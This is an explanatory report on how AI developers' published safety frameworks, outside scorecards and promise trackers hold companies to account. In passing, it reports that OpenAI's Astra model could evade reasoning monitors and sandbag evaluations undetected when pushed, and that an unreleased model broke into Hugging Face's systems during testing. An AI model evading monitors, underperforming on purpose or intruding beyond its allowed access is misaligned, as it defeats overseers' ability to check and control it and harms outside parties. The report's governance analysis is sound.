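# How published AI safety plans are turned into accountability

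## What AI developers have promised and what holding them to it requires

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will manage severe risks from its models: what it will test for, what safeguards it will apply, and when it will hold a model back or stop work on it. Most of the companies that write them are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. The main worries are that a model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, carry out large cyberattacks, escape its developer's control, or speed up AI research so much that no one can manage the results.

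Companies wrote the first frameworks as voluntary promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still uses the word "voluntary". GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that legislators in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these frameworks for their own rules. Researchers, plaintiffs and employees have also tried to hold companies to what they wrote. How far anyone can do so depends first on what the companies promised.

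### How a framework works

In most frameworks, the developer names a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability, and promises what it will do if a model reaches it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve frameworks for the organisation SaferAI. In the ideal it measures them against, if a measure of risk passes a set level, a measure of how well the safeguards work must also pass a set level. If the company cannot manage that, it should pause development or deployment.

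OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each, "High" and "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacks, for instance by automating a whole operation against reasonably hardened targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal. A High model needs tighter security, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developer's intentions) before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

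Safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, blocking those requests with a filter, giving access only to vetted customers, and monitoring what the model does. They also include protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

At OpenAI, staff test the model and report the results. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards suffice, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee decides. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the panel's members and can act without them, though the board may reverse a decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with a Responsible Scaling Officer, and the two then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. The board and the trust must also approve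 the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models create much of the risk anyway. So at both companies, the person responsible for revenue and release dates has a large or final say in whether a model is safe enough.

The public mainly sees the system card, a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarises the card for GPT-6 Astra, the company's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. It reports better resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards), but also some findings that are unfavourable to OpenAI. Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did, and when instructed to, it could sometimes evade the monitors that read that reasoning. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months,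 which covers certain models that it uses only internally.

### From the White House to Seoul

The first major set of promises to a government came in July 2023, when seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple followed in July 2024, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. The companies undertook to:

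- attack their own models in search of flaws, and bring in outsiders to do the same
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect unreleased model weights
- reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities
- help people recognise AI-generated content
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do
- research risks to society
- put AI to work on large social problems

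Companies faced no penalty for breaking these promises, and nobody was responsible for checking whether they kept them. Only the sixth of the eight commitments required a company to publish anything. The wording was so loose that Wang and colleagues had to split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score any company.

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. OpenAI's framework followed in December. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, a larger group of companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish their own frameworks, and twelve companies had done so by the time of the SaferAI study. These documents are far more detailed than the White House list, but each company writes its own and so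 decides how hard its promises will be to break.

### Five conditions for a promise to bind

A promise binds a company if the company would keep it even when it would rather not. For a published safety promise, that takes five things:

1. The wording is definite enough for the company to break it.
2. Outsiders can see the relevant facts.
3. Someone is entitled to judge.
4. A breach costs the company more than it gains.
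5. The company cannot rewrite the text at will.

Suppose a developer publishes this sentence: "If a model reaches high cyber capability, we will apply safeguard X before release." It can fail on every count, even though it sounds firm.

**Wording.** What a promise requires depends partly on how the developer defines "high". OpenAI's definition relies on phrases such as "reasonably hardened", and the panel that applies it uses overall judgment as well as test scores. "Release" may leave out internal deployment or a preview for chosen customers. A filter that anyone can get around still satisfies "apply safeguard X" unless the promise fixes how well X must work. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework sets no level of assurance and so "isn't much of a commitment". Stelling and colleagues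 found that most companies attach phrases like "may consider" to significant steps, including a pause in development.

A more precise commitment would name a test, a passing score and how many hours outside testers must try and fail to defeat X. But tests become outdated. Anthropic dropped its prespecified evaluations in 2024, arguing that fixed tests can miss new risks or turn out stricter than the danger warrants.

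**Facts.** An outsider needs to know how the model scored, whether X was running on the day of release, and how well it worked. Anyone with an account can probe X in the public product, but the score comes from the company, which picks most of the tests and may redact what it publishes. Even the company may not know what its model can do. OpenAI reported that Astra, when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected.

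Holding a developer to its plan requires someone with the authority to decide whether the developer broke it. If a critic alleges a breach, the developer can reply that the model never reached the "high" threshold. Inside the company, the chief executive settles such disputes. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but the reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were sound. In California, a developer can face a fine for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

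**Cost.** The fourth condition can be put as an inequality:

*p × L > G*

Here *p* is the chance that someone finds the company in breach, *L* is the company's loss if they do, and *G* is its gain from breaching. The loss may be a fine, resignations, lost customers, or a delay to the next product. The gain is mostly saved time and computing power, plus whatever the company earns by releasing sooner. The first three conditions all affect *p*. If outsiders have a 50% chance of learning that X was missing, and then a 40% chance of getting a ruling that this was a breach, *p* is only 20%.

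OpenAI has given some idea of how large *G* can be. During testing, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Then, in August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a different model, Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused part of its training for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold, and added monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

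Now let X be monitoring of that sort, and suppose the developer spends $100 million a year on running the model. Skipping X saves about $20 million. With *p* at 0.2, the loss from being caught has to exceed $100 million before honesty is the cheaper choice. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so a single fine would be at most a hundredth of that. Even if detection were certain, another $19 million would have to come from somewhere else. The running cost and the probabilities are invented, but the gap is wide enough that moderate changes to them would not close it. Most of the loss would have to come from losing staff or customers, or from a forced delay.

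The inequality covers only breaches that a company weighs up beforehand, and some failures are oversights. OpenAI's chief scientist said the new monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A larger penalty might have made the company more careful, but it may be that nobody there had decided that skipping the monitoring was worth the risk.

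A developer can avoid breaking an inconvenient safety commitment by rewriting it first. It can raise the threshold that triggers a safeguard a week before release, or replace the safeguard with "comparable measures". At OpenAI, changes to the framework go through the same process as any other safety decision, and the chief executive has the final say. Anthropic needs its board's approval, must consult its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and has to publish the new text and a log of the changes by the day they take effect. Anthropic therefore can't change its policy secretly, but it can still do so quickly, and it issued five versions between February and July 2026. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the February rewrite broke promises many people had relied on.

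Developers need some freedom to revise their plans, because thresholds written two years ahead will often be wrong. Anthropic has had to rework its threshold for automated research more than once because it proved hard to measure. A notice period, or a rule that no change applies to a model already in training, would meet the fifth condition while still allowing revisions.

### Why competition and secrecy get in the way

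Competition raises *G*, because a developer that waits may lose customers and researchers to one that does not. It probably also lowers *L*, since a breach looks less shocking when rivals have weaker safeguards. Anthropic gives competition as its reason for loosening its policy in 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The current policy lists what the company plans to do regardless of others separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic declines to commit to the second list unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

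OpenAI has a clause for the same situation. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. These conditions do limit OpenAI, but Stelling and colleagues warn that when several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, standards can fall across the industry.

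Secrecy lowers *p*, though companies often have defensible reasons for it. A full description of how a company guards its model weights would help someone steal them. Anthropic may redact its risk reports to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety, or to comply with the law, but it promises to disclose that each redaction exists. Models in internal deployment are even harder to check because outsiders can't try them. Even basic facts about who does the safety work can remain in dispute. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

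Secrecy between rivals makes the competition problem worse. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead, or if all competitors with comparable models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. It concedes that it will often not know enough to tell whether either condition is met.

### The case that companies will keep their promises anyway

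A developer has its own reasons to do much of what its framework requires. A model that can attack hardened systems can attack its developer's own systems, and in the Hugging Face incident OpenAI's models also compromised part of the company's internal research infrastructure. Reputation affects whom a company can hire and how regulators treat it, and Stelling and colleagues cite research that companies often respond to public evaluation for those reasons. Anthropic says that a public goal also forces teams to do work that would otherwise lose out to commercial priorities, and it counts this among the past successes of its policy. Such reasons reduce *G* in the inequality. Where they bring it below zero, the company keeps its promise without outside pressure, and loose wording does little harm because it lets staff adapt as they learn.

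The events of August 2026 give this view some support. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded one evening that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and it announced this the next day. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, at what it later called great cost. It is hard to say how much of this the framework caused. The Hugging Face breach had already led OpenAI to suspend some research, and the company cites both the breach and the Astra finding as reasons for the slowdown. A developer whose model had just broken into another company might have done the same without a framework.

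Self-interest is a weaker guarantee when safety and commercial advantage conflict for long, and the developers seem to agree. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for labs to act collectively and for government measures that "shift incentives". Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are good enough.

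## Scorecards that grade the quality of safety plans

A scorecard is a public, outside assessment that grades developers' safety plans against a common list of criteria. The graders cannot fine anyone or delay a release, so a bad grade hurts a developer only if its employees, customers, investors or regulators care about it.

The two most detailed scorecards come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and SaferAI. The institute grades companies' safety practices as a whole, while SaferAI grades only the text of their safety frameworks.

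### Making the AI Safety Index

The institute has published four editions of its index since November 2024. For the latest, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), released in July, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

- **Risk assessment** (6 indicators): which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, and whether outsiders check the tests
- **Current harms** (9): results on safety benchmarks, privacy, past incidents, military use
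- **Safety frameworks** (4): how the published plan identifies, measures, treats and governs risk
- **Existential safety** (4): plans and research for keeping control of systems that match or exceed human abilities
- **Governance and accountability** (4): legal structure and protection for whistleblowers
- **Information sharing** (10): what the company publishes, which voluntary schemes it joins, how it lobbies

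The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on safety incidents and military use. It picked companies mainly by their rank on a public leaderboard of model performance, and made sure to include at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia.

Staff then gathered system cards, research papers, policy documents, benchmark results and press reports up to 3 June 2026. They also sent each company 35 questions about matters that companies seldom disclose, such as their financial ties to outside testers and how they handle internal deployment. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

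The reviewers, most of them professors of AI or governance, received this evidence sorted by company and indicator. Each graded the domains closest to their own expertise from A+ to F against a fixed standard, and could weight the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. It published the evidence and the averages but kept individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers behind a C agreed or were split.

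The table shows the results alongside the overall scores from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025).

| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Score, Dec. 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 2.67 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
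| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 2.31 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 2.08 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 1.10 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | 1.12 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | 0.98 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 1.17 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | 1.02 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
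| Mistral | F (0.33) | not graded | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Some of the most useful findings are facts rather than grades. Four of the nine companies (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) have not published a safety framework. No company had tested the flagship model under review in a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people cause harm. OpenAI disclosed that its staff were using the model widely inside the company before outside testers had finished their work. No other company disclosed how its outside testing related to internal deployment, so OpenAI drew criticism partly because it disclosed more than the others.

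Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta improved. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C after losing 0.03 points, because the boundary between the two grades is 2.3 (the text of the July report still gives it a C+). The falls at xAI and DeepSeek are much larger, but it is hard to say how much of them reflects a change in conduct, because the grading also changed. Two reviewers had left the panel and one had joined, and two indicators had been added, both under current harms. xAI had stopped answering the survey, while Meta had answered it after skipping the previous round, and a company that answers gives the reviewers more to credit. Survey replies don't explain every change, though, since Z.ai answered both times and still lost 0.24 points.

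Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- between the two editions, even though Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in the same period. One reviewer thought this change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But reviewers also credited the framework for its detailed thresholds and for arranging outside reviews, which may have outweighed the lost promise. A reader who saw only the grade would have concluded that the framework had become stronger.

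### How an average can hide a failure

To combine letters, the institute turns them into numbers: 4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B, 2.0 for a C, 1.0 for a D and 0 for an F, with about 0.3 more for a plus and 0.3 less for a minus. Anthropic's six domain grades, in the order of the table, give:

*(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 15.3 / 6 = 2.55*

The published score is 2.66. The difference probably comes from rounding: the institute averages the exact domain scores, and seems to round down when it prints them as letters. (A score of 2.66 lies much closer to a B- than to a C+, yet Anthropic received a C+.)

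If the reviewers had failed Anthropic on existential safety, the sum would have fallen to 14.0 and the average to 2.33, which is still a C+. Starting from the published 2.66 instead gives about 2.4, also a C+. So a company could score zero on its plans for keeping control of highly capable systems and still have the best overall grade in the table. In less extreme cases in July, Meta failed existential safety and received a D+ overall, and Z.ai failed three of its six domains and still passed.

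Averaging makes sense if strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. That is doubtful here, because publishing a model's instructions does nothing to stop the model from escaping its developer's control. If the institute had instead given each company its lowest domain grade, six of the nine would have failed and none would have scored above a D+.

Each of the six domains counts equally toward the total, though information sharing has ten indicators and existential safety has four. If reviewers weight indicators evenly within a domain, a single existential-safety indicator is worth 1/24 of the overall score and a single information-sharing indicator 1/60. Someone who thinks the biggest risks lie in loss of control might still want existential safety to count for far more. Readers can apply their own weights to the published domain grades.

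### Grading the text alone

SaferAI's study avoids some of these problems by grading less. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total score. Risk identification covers how a company finds and models dangers, and risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and what measurements would trigger action. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and risk governance covers who decides and who checks.

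For each criterion, a researcher compared the framework with a checklist and gave it one of seven marks between 0% and 100%. Wording such as "we may consider" earned a lower mark than "we will". Two other researchers checked the marks for consistency. For each of its 780 marks, the study prints the quotation, the reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company that disputes a mark can point to the sentence it thinks SaferAI misread. A company can't do this with the Future of Life Institute's confidential grades.

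Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, an Emirati company, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores are for the 2025 frameworks, before Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Such a company can outscore all the companies it copies. For example, if there were only two criteria of equal weight, and one company scored 80% and 0% on them while another scored 0% and 80%, each would average 40%, but a company that copied the better half of each plan would score 80%.

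| Dimension | Median | With every best existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

This weakens the excuse that AI risk management is too young for firmer commitments. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow risk committees and internal audits from banks or airlines. In risk analysis, even the best practices score poorly, and the methods may not exist yet. However, on 16 of the 65 criteria the best mark went to a company outside the five leading developers, and a company whose models are far from dangerous can promise a great deal without expecting to have to keep those promises.

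Stelling and colleagues' most important finding for accountability was that commitments were often too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do, or to determine afterwards whether it had kept its word. For instance, an earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI research, such as by doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. Outsiders could have debated whether progress had doubled, but the next version referred only to "historical rates". All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk they would accept.

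The two scorecards disagree in places, mostly because they grade different things. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, whose framework uses more discretionary phrasing, while the institute's reviewers put Google DeepMind well ahead overall. Their grades can differ widely even for frameworks alone. SaferAI gave Anthropic only 34%, yet the institute's panel gave the later version of its policy a B-, using criteria and evidence that came from SaferAI. The panel seems to have applied a much more lenient standard.

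Researchers for Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index score how much companies disclose about their models, whether or not the disclosures are reassuring. One criterion is whether a developer discloses the main sources of user data it trains on. OpenAI scores zero on this in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* because it had not disclosed them. The main finding of the third and latest edition, published in December 2025, was that transparency is declining, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Stanford University (2025) named training data and environmental impact as areas where companies disclose too little. The decline also matters for the other scorecards, because their graders depend on what companies choose to publish.

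### Objections to the grades

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI and describes the index as a way to create "reputational pressure". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several reviewers are prominent researchers and advocates who share the institute's worries. The institute replies that it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and that they alone set the grades.

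That answers the charge of biased grading better than the charge of biased criteria. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators reward cooperation with the institute. One credits companies for answering its survey, and the other for endorsing its October 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company can reasonably reject that statement and still run a careful safety programme. But with even weighting, the two indicators make up only 1/30 of the overall score, or at most 0.14 points. That could move a company across a grade boundary, but it could not close the 0.69-point gap between Google DeepMind and Meta.

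SaferAI also has a conflict of interest, since it helped G42 write the framework that came third. It discloses this in the study, and readers can check G42's marks against the printed quotations.

Mistral, which came last in the index, told Axios that the approach penalises companies that release their model weights. It said its customers can add whatever safety controls they need. Mistral has a point about some indicators. For example, one covers whether a company stops users from removing safeguards by retraining the model, which is close to impossible once anyone can download it. But a company that releases its weights can still publish a safety framework. Mistral promised at the Seoul summit to publish one, and Stelling and colleagues list it among six companies that had not done so.

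**The graders assess what companies write rather than what they do.** The Future of Life Institute concedes that it must assume companies' reports are truthful, and that it cannot assess basics such as how well a company protects its model weights. It tries to compensate with benchmark results, incident records and evidence of tests that companies have run. SaferAI looks only at the framework, so a company's marks for a promise do not depend on whether it keeps it. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing its evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a system card.

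Stelling and colleagues reply that a framework is supposed to let outsiders hold a company to account, so a company with excellent but unpublished practices deserves a low score. That is fair if the score measures how well outsiders can check a company's promises. It would be a mistake to treat it as a measure of how safe the company is, and they say that without independent audits, outsiders can't tell whether a company's practices are better or worse than its framework suggests.

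**Companies can write their frameworks to fit the criteria.** If firm language earns marks, a company can hire someone to add it. SaferAI checks whether a framework contains a threshold, but not whether the company has set it low enough to catch a dangerous model in time. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but argue that detailed criteria show a company exactly what to fix, and that outside audits and fines for breaking a published framework could deter insincere promises.

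The index is harder to game because a company cannot know how seven reviewers will weigh its evidence. But its grades are also less consistent, since a grade may change because a reviewer has left, without the company ever learning why.

### Whether a grade has changed what a company does

Crediting a scorecard with a change would take evidence that the change came after the grade, addressed the criticism, was not already under way, and had no better explanation. OpenAI's whistleblowing policy seems at first to be the most promising case. The institute grades companies on whether they publish such a policy, and OpenAI was the first frontier developer to publish one.

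The index could not have prompted OpenAI to publish its whistleblowing policy, because the policy came out in October 2024 and the first edition of the index appeared in November. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, insiders had complained that July that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before they went to regulators. OpenAI denied that it had ever tried to prevent such disclosures. The Future of Life Institute, which produces the index, does not claim credit for the policy. Its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) points out that OpenAI acted only after media reports about its restrictive agreements.

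Outside assessment is more likely to have influenced OpenAI's revision of the policy in January 2026, though the assessors were different. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies, had reviewed the original and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. AIWI found in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that the new version, which was 13 pages long instead of three, addressed eight of them at least in part. But OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before it received the review. The new policy also cites California's SB 53, a law that includes protections for AI whistleblowers and took effect that month. OpenAI (2026) gave no reason for the revision in its announcement. AIWI may have improved the details, but the law alone could explain the timing.

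Anthropic offers the strongest evidence that the index influences companies. In July 2025 the institute criticised every company except OpenAI for keeping its whistleblowing policy private. That autumn Anthropic answered the institute's survey and said it would publish more soon. In December it published a policy covering breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls it the first AI company to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal. The timing and subject of the policy are consistent with the index having had an effect, but AIWI had been campaigning publicly since July for companies to publish these policies, with more than 35 signatories, and SB 53 had become law in September. Anthropic had supported that law, so it may have intended to publish anyway. The survey probably helped by getting the company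 to state its intention to an outsider who would check a few months later.

One change almost certainly came from the index. In December 2025 the institute advised Meta to fill in its survey, and in 2026 Meta did, which companies do only because of the index. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, citing participation by more than half of them. But DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud ignored the same advice and xAI dropped out, so the number of participants stayed at five while the number of companies under review rose from eight to nine.

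More demanding advice has had less effect. In December the institute told Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to make their thresholds measurable, and in July it repeated this to all three. Several companies published fuller frameworks between the two editions, but the institute itself links their timing to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU. This record suggests that a scorecard can get a company to answer questions and perhaps to publish a document somewhat sooner. There is no documented case in which a grade led a developer to delay a model or add an expensive safeguard.

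### Evidence from restaurants and chemical plants

Other industries have used grades and voluntary codes long enough for economists to measure the results. The best-known study of grading is Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). In 1998 Los Angeles County began issuing hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Inspectors already scored restaurants, so the main change was that customers could see the result at the door. Jin and Leslie compared inspection scores, revenue and hospital admissions before and after the change, using the rest of California as a comparison for admissions.

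Restaurants' inspection scores went up. Revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A grade and fell by 1% at those with a C, which gave owners a reason to care about their grades. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness dropped by about 20%, and Jin and Leslie concluded that restaurants had really become cleaner.

The finding about illness has not held up. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reanalysed it with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They found that a very large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades were introduced, so illness in Los Angeles would have fallen afterwards anyway. Neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading showed the same drop. Inspection scores did rise, so the grades may still have improved kitchens, but the evidence does not show that fewer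 people got sick as a result. A rise in AI safety grades would also need to be checked against actual outcomes.

Conditions for grading were also far better in Los Angeles than they are in AI. County inspectors could walk into any kitchen, whereas the institute's reviewers see only what companies publish or choose to disclose in a survey. A diner who sees a C can easily eat next door, but a business that has built its software around one company's model can't switch so easily. Most of the risks that the index covers would fall on people who aren't customers.

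The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is closer to how AI companies write their own frameworks. The main American trade association for chemical makers set it up after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members had to pledge to follow codes of good practice, but the association had no outside auditors check on them and did not punish those who fell short. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 paper by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the US government's register of toxic emissions. It weighted emissions by toxicity and allowed for each plant's size and line of business.

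Members had polluted more than comparable companies before the programme started. Afterwards they improved no faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox suggest that, without sanctions, poor performers could join for the sake of appearances. The study cannot show that joining made a company worse, because members and non-members may have differed in ways that the emissions data did not capture. But it shows that an industry can adopt detailed safety codes, with public commitments from its largest companies, without measurably improving.

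## Trackers that check whether particular promises were kept

A tracker is an outside record of whether a developer kept, broke or changed a particular promise. For example, a tracker can show whether xAI published its safety framework by the date it had promised, which the overall F that the Future of Life Institute gave xAI in July 2026 cannot show. Because a tracker doesn't measure how strong a promise is, a company can get full marks for keeping a very weak one.

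People who run these trackers start with the exact wording of a promise and decide what evidence would show that it was kept. They then search the public record, publish a verdict with its sources, and let the company respond. Some also ask the company about its progress before they publish. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, wrote to Amazon about the company's White House commitments and a separate accord on AI in elections. It gave Amazon about four weeks to describe its progress, ahead of a report due in February.

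### Scoring the White House commitments

The most thorough check of this kind, a study by Wang and colleagues, covers all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. It scores each company on 30 yes-or-no indicators, for a total of 480 verdicts, and each indicator quotes the text of a commitment. The researchers searched only what the companies had published up to the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each point. They agreed on 363 of the 480 verdicts, and the whole team settled the rest.

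The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while most of the others had signed more than a year before it.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Help people recognise AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can and cannot do | 7 | 64% |
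| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Attack their own models in search of flaws | 3 | 35% |
| Put AI to work on large social problems | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities | 2 | 34% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The top score, for labelling AI-generated audio and images, is inflated because half of the companies made no models that produce such content and got most of their points for labelling automatically. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, which is still the best result in the study. On public reporting, all 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them, but only five published safety evaluations.

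Companies scored lowest on security of model weights. Eleven scored zero, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) each met two of the three indicators. The study gives two different averages because its charts give Palantir full marks and its text gives it zero. The other companies' scores total 267 percentage points, so the average across all 16 companies is 17% if Palantir scored zero and 23% if it scored 100%.

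A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company protected its weights. They acknowledge that a company may have kept a promise without publishing anything about it, but they think it fair to count silence against the companies, since the companies made these promises in public and had spoken in favour of transparency. They accept that security justifies some secrecy, but at least one company met each of the three indicators, so they argue that the others could probably disclose more without much danger. This is a good argument for more disclosure, but a zero is still weak evidence about how well a silent company guards its models.

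The scoring was also lenient in that Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when a company did other things that worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child sexual exploitation.

The scores also cannot show that signing changed what any company did. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. The researchers suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. Some signatories, such as Salesforce and Palantir, mostly don't develop large models, so a promise to protect model weights was barely relevant to them. The study recommends that companies report what they did about a promise six months after making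 it, partly so that outsiders can tell what they would have done anyway.

### The Midas Project and AI Lab Watch

The Midas Project, an American watchdog nonprofit founded in 2024, built a tracker to check whether sixteen companies had kept their promise at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks by 10 February 2025. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of them had not fulfilled every part of the promise. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The tracker splits the promise into five components and also rates the quality of the published plans, so it is partly a scorecard.

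In March 2026 The Midas Project still listed the Seoul tracker on its home page, but the description dated from the deadline, so the tracker seems to be more a snapshot of early 2025 than a running record. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a simpler list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, of the companies that have published a framework and the Seoul signatories that have not.

The Midas Project's other tracker, Watchtower, records changes to companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them, and it was still adding cases in 2026. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the organisation's newsletter, summarises several of these cases, including an allegation that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required. Watchtower also covers Anthropic's rewriting of its policy. A record of old versions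 is useful because readers might otherwise have only the new text after a company replaces a promise.

AI Lab Watch was a one-person project by Zach Stein-Perlman, who described it at its 2024 launch as unincorporated and unfunded. It graded companies on safety and listed their commitments on a separate page, which he intended to keep up to date. In 2025 he rebuilt the scorecard and started a second site to check companies' claims about their tests for dangerous capabilities. He said the second site was almost the only analysis of those tests he knew of.

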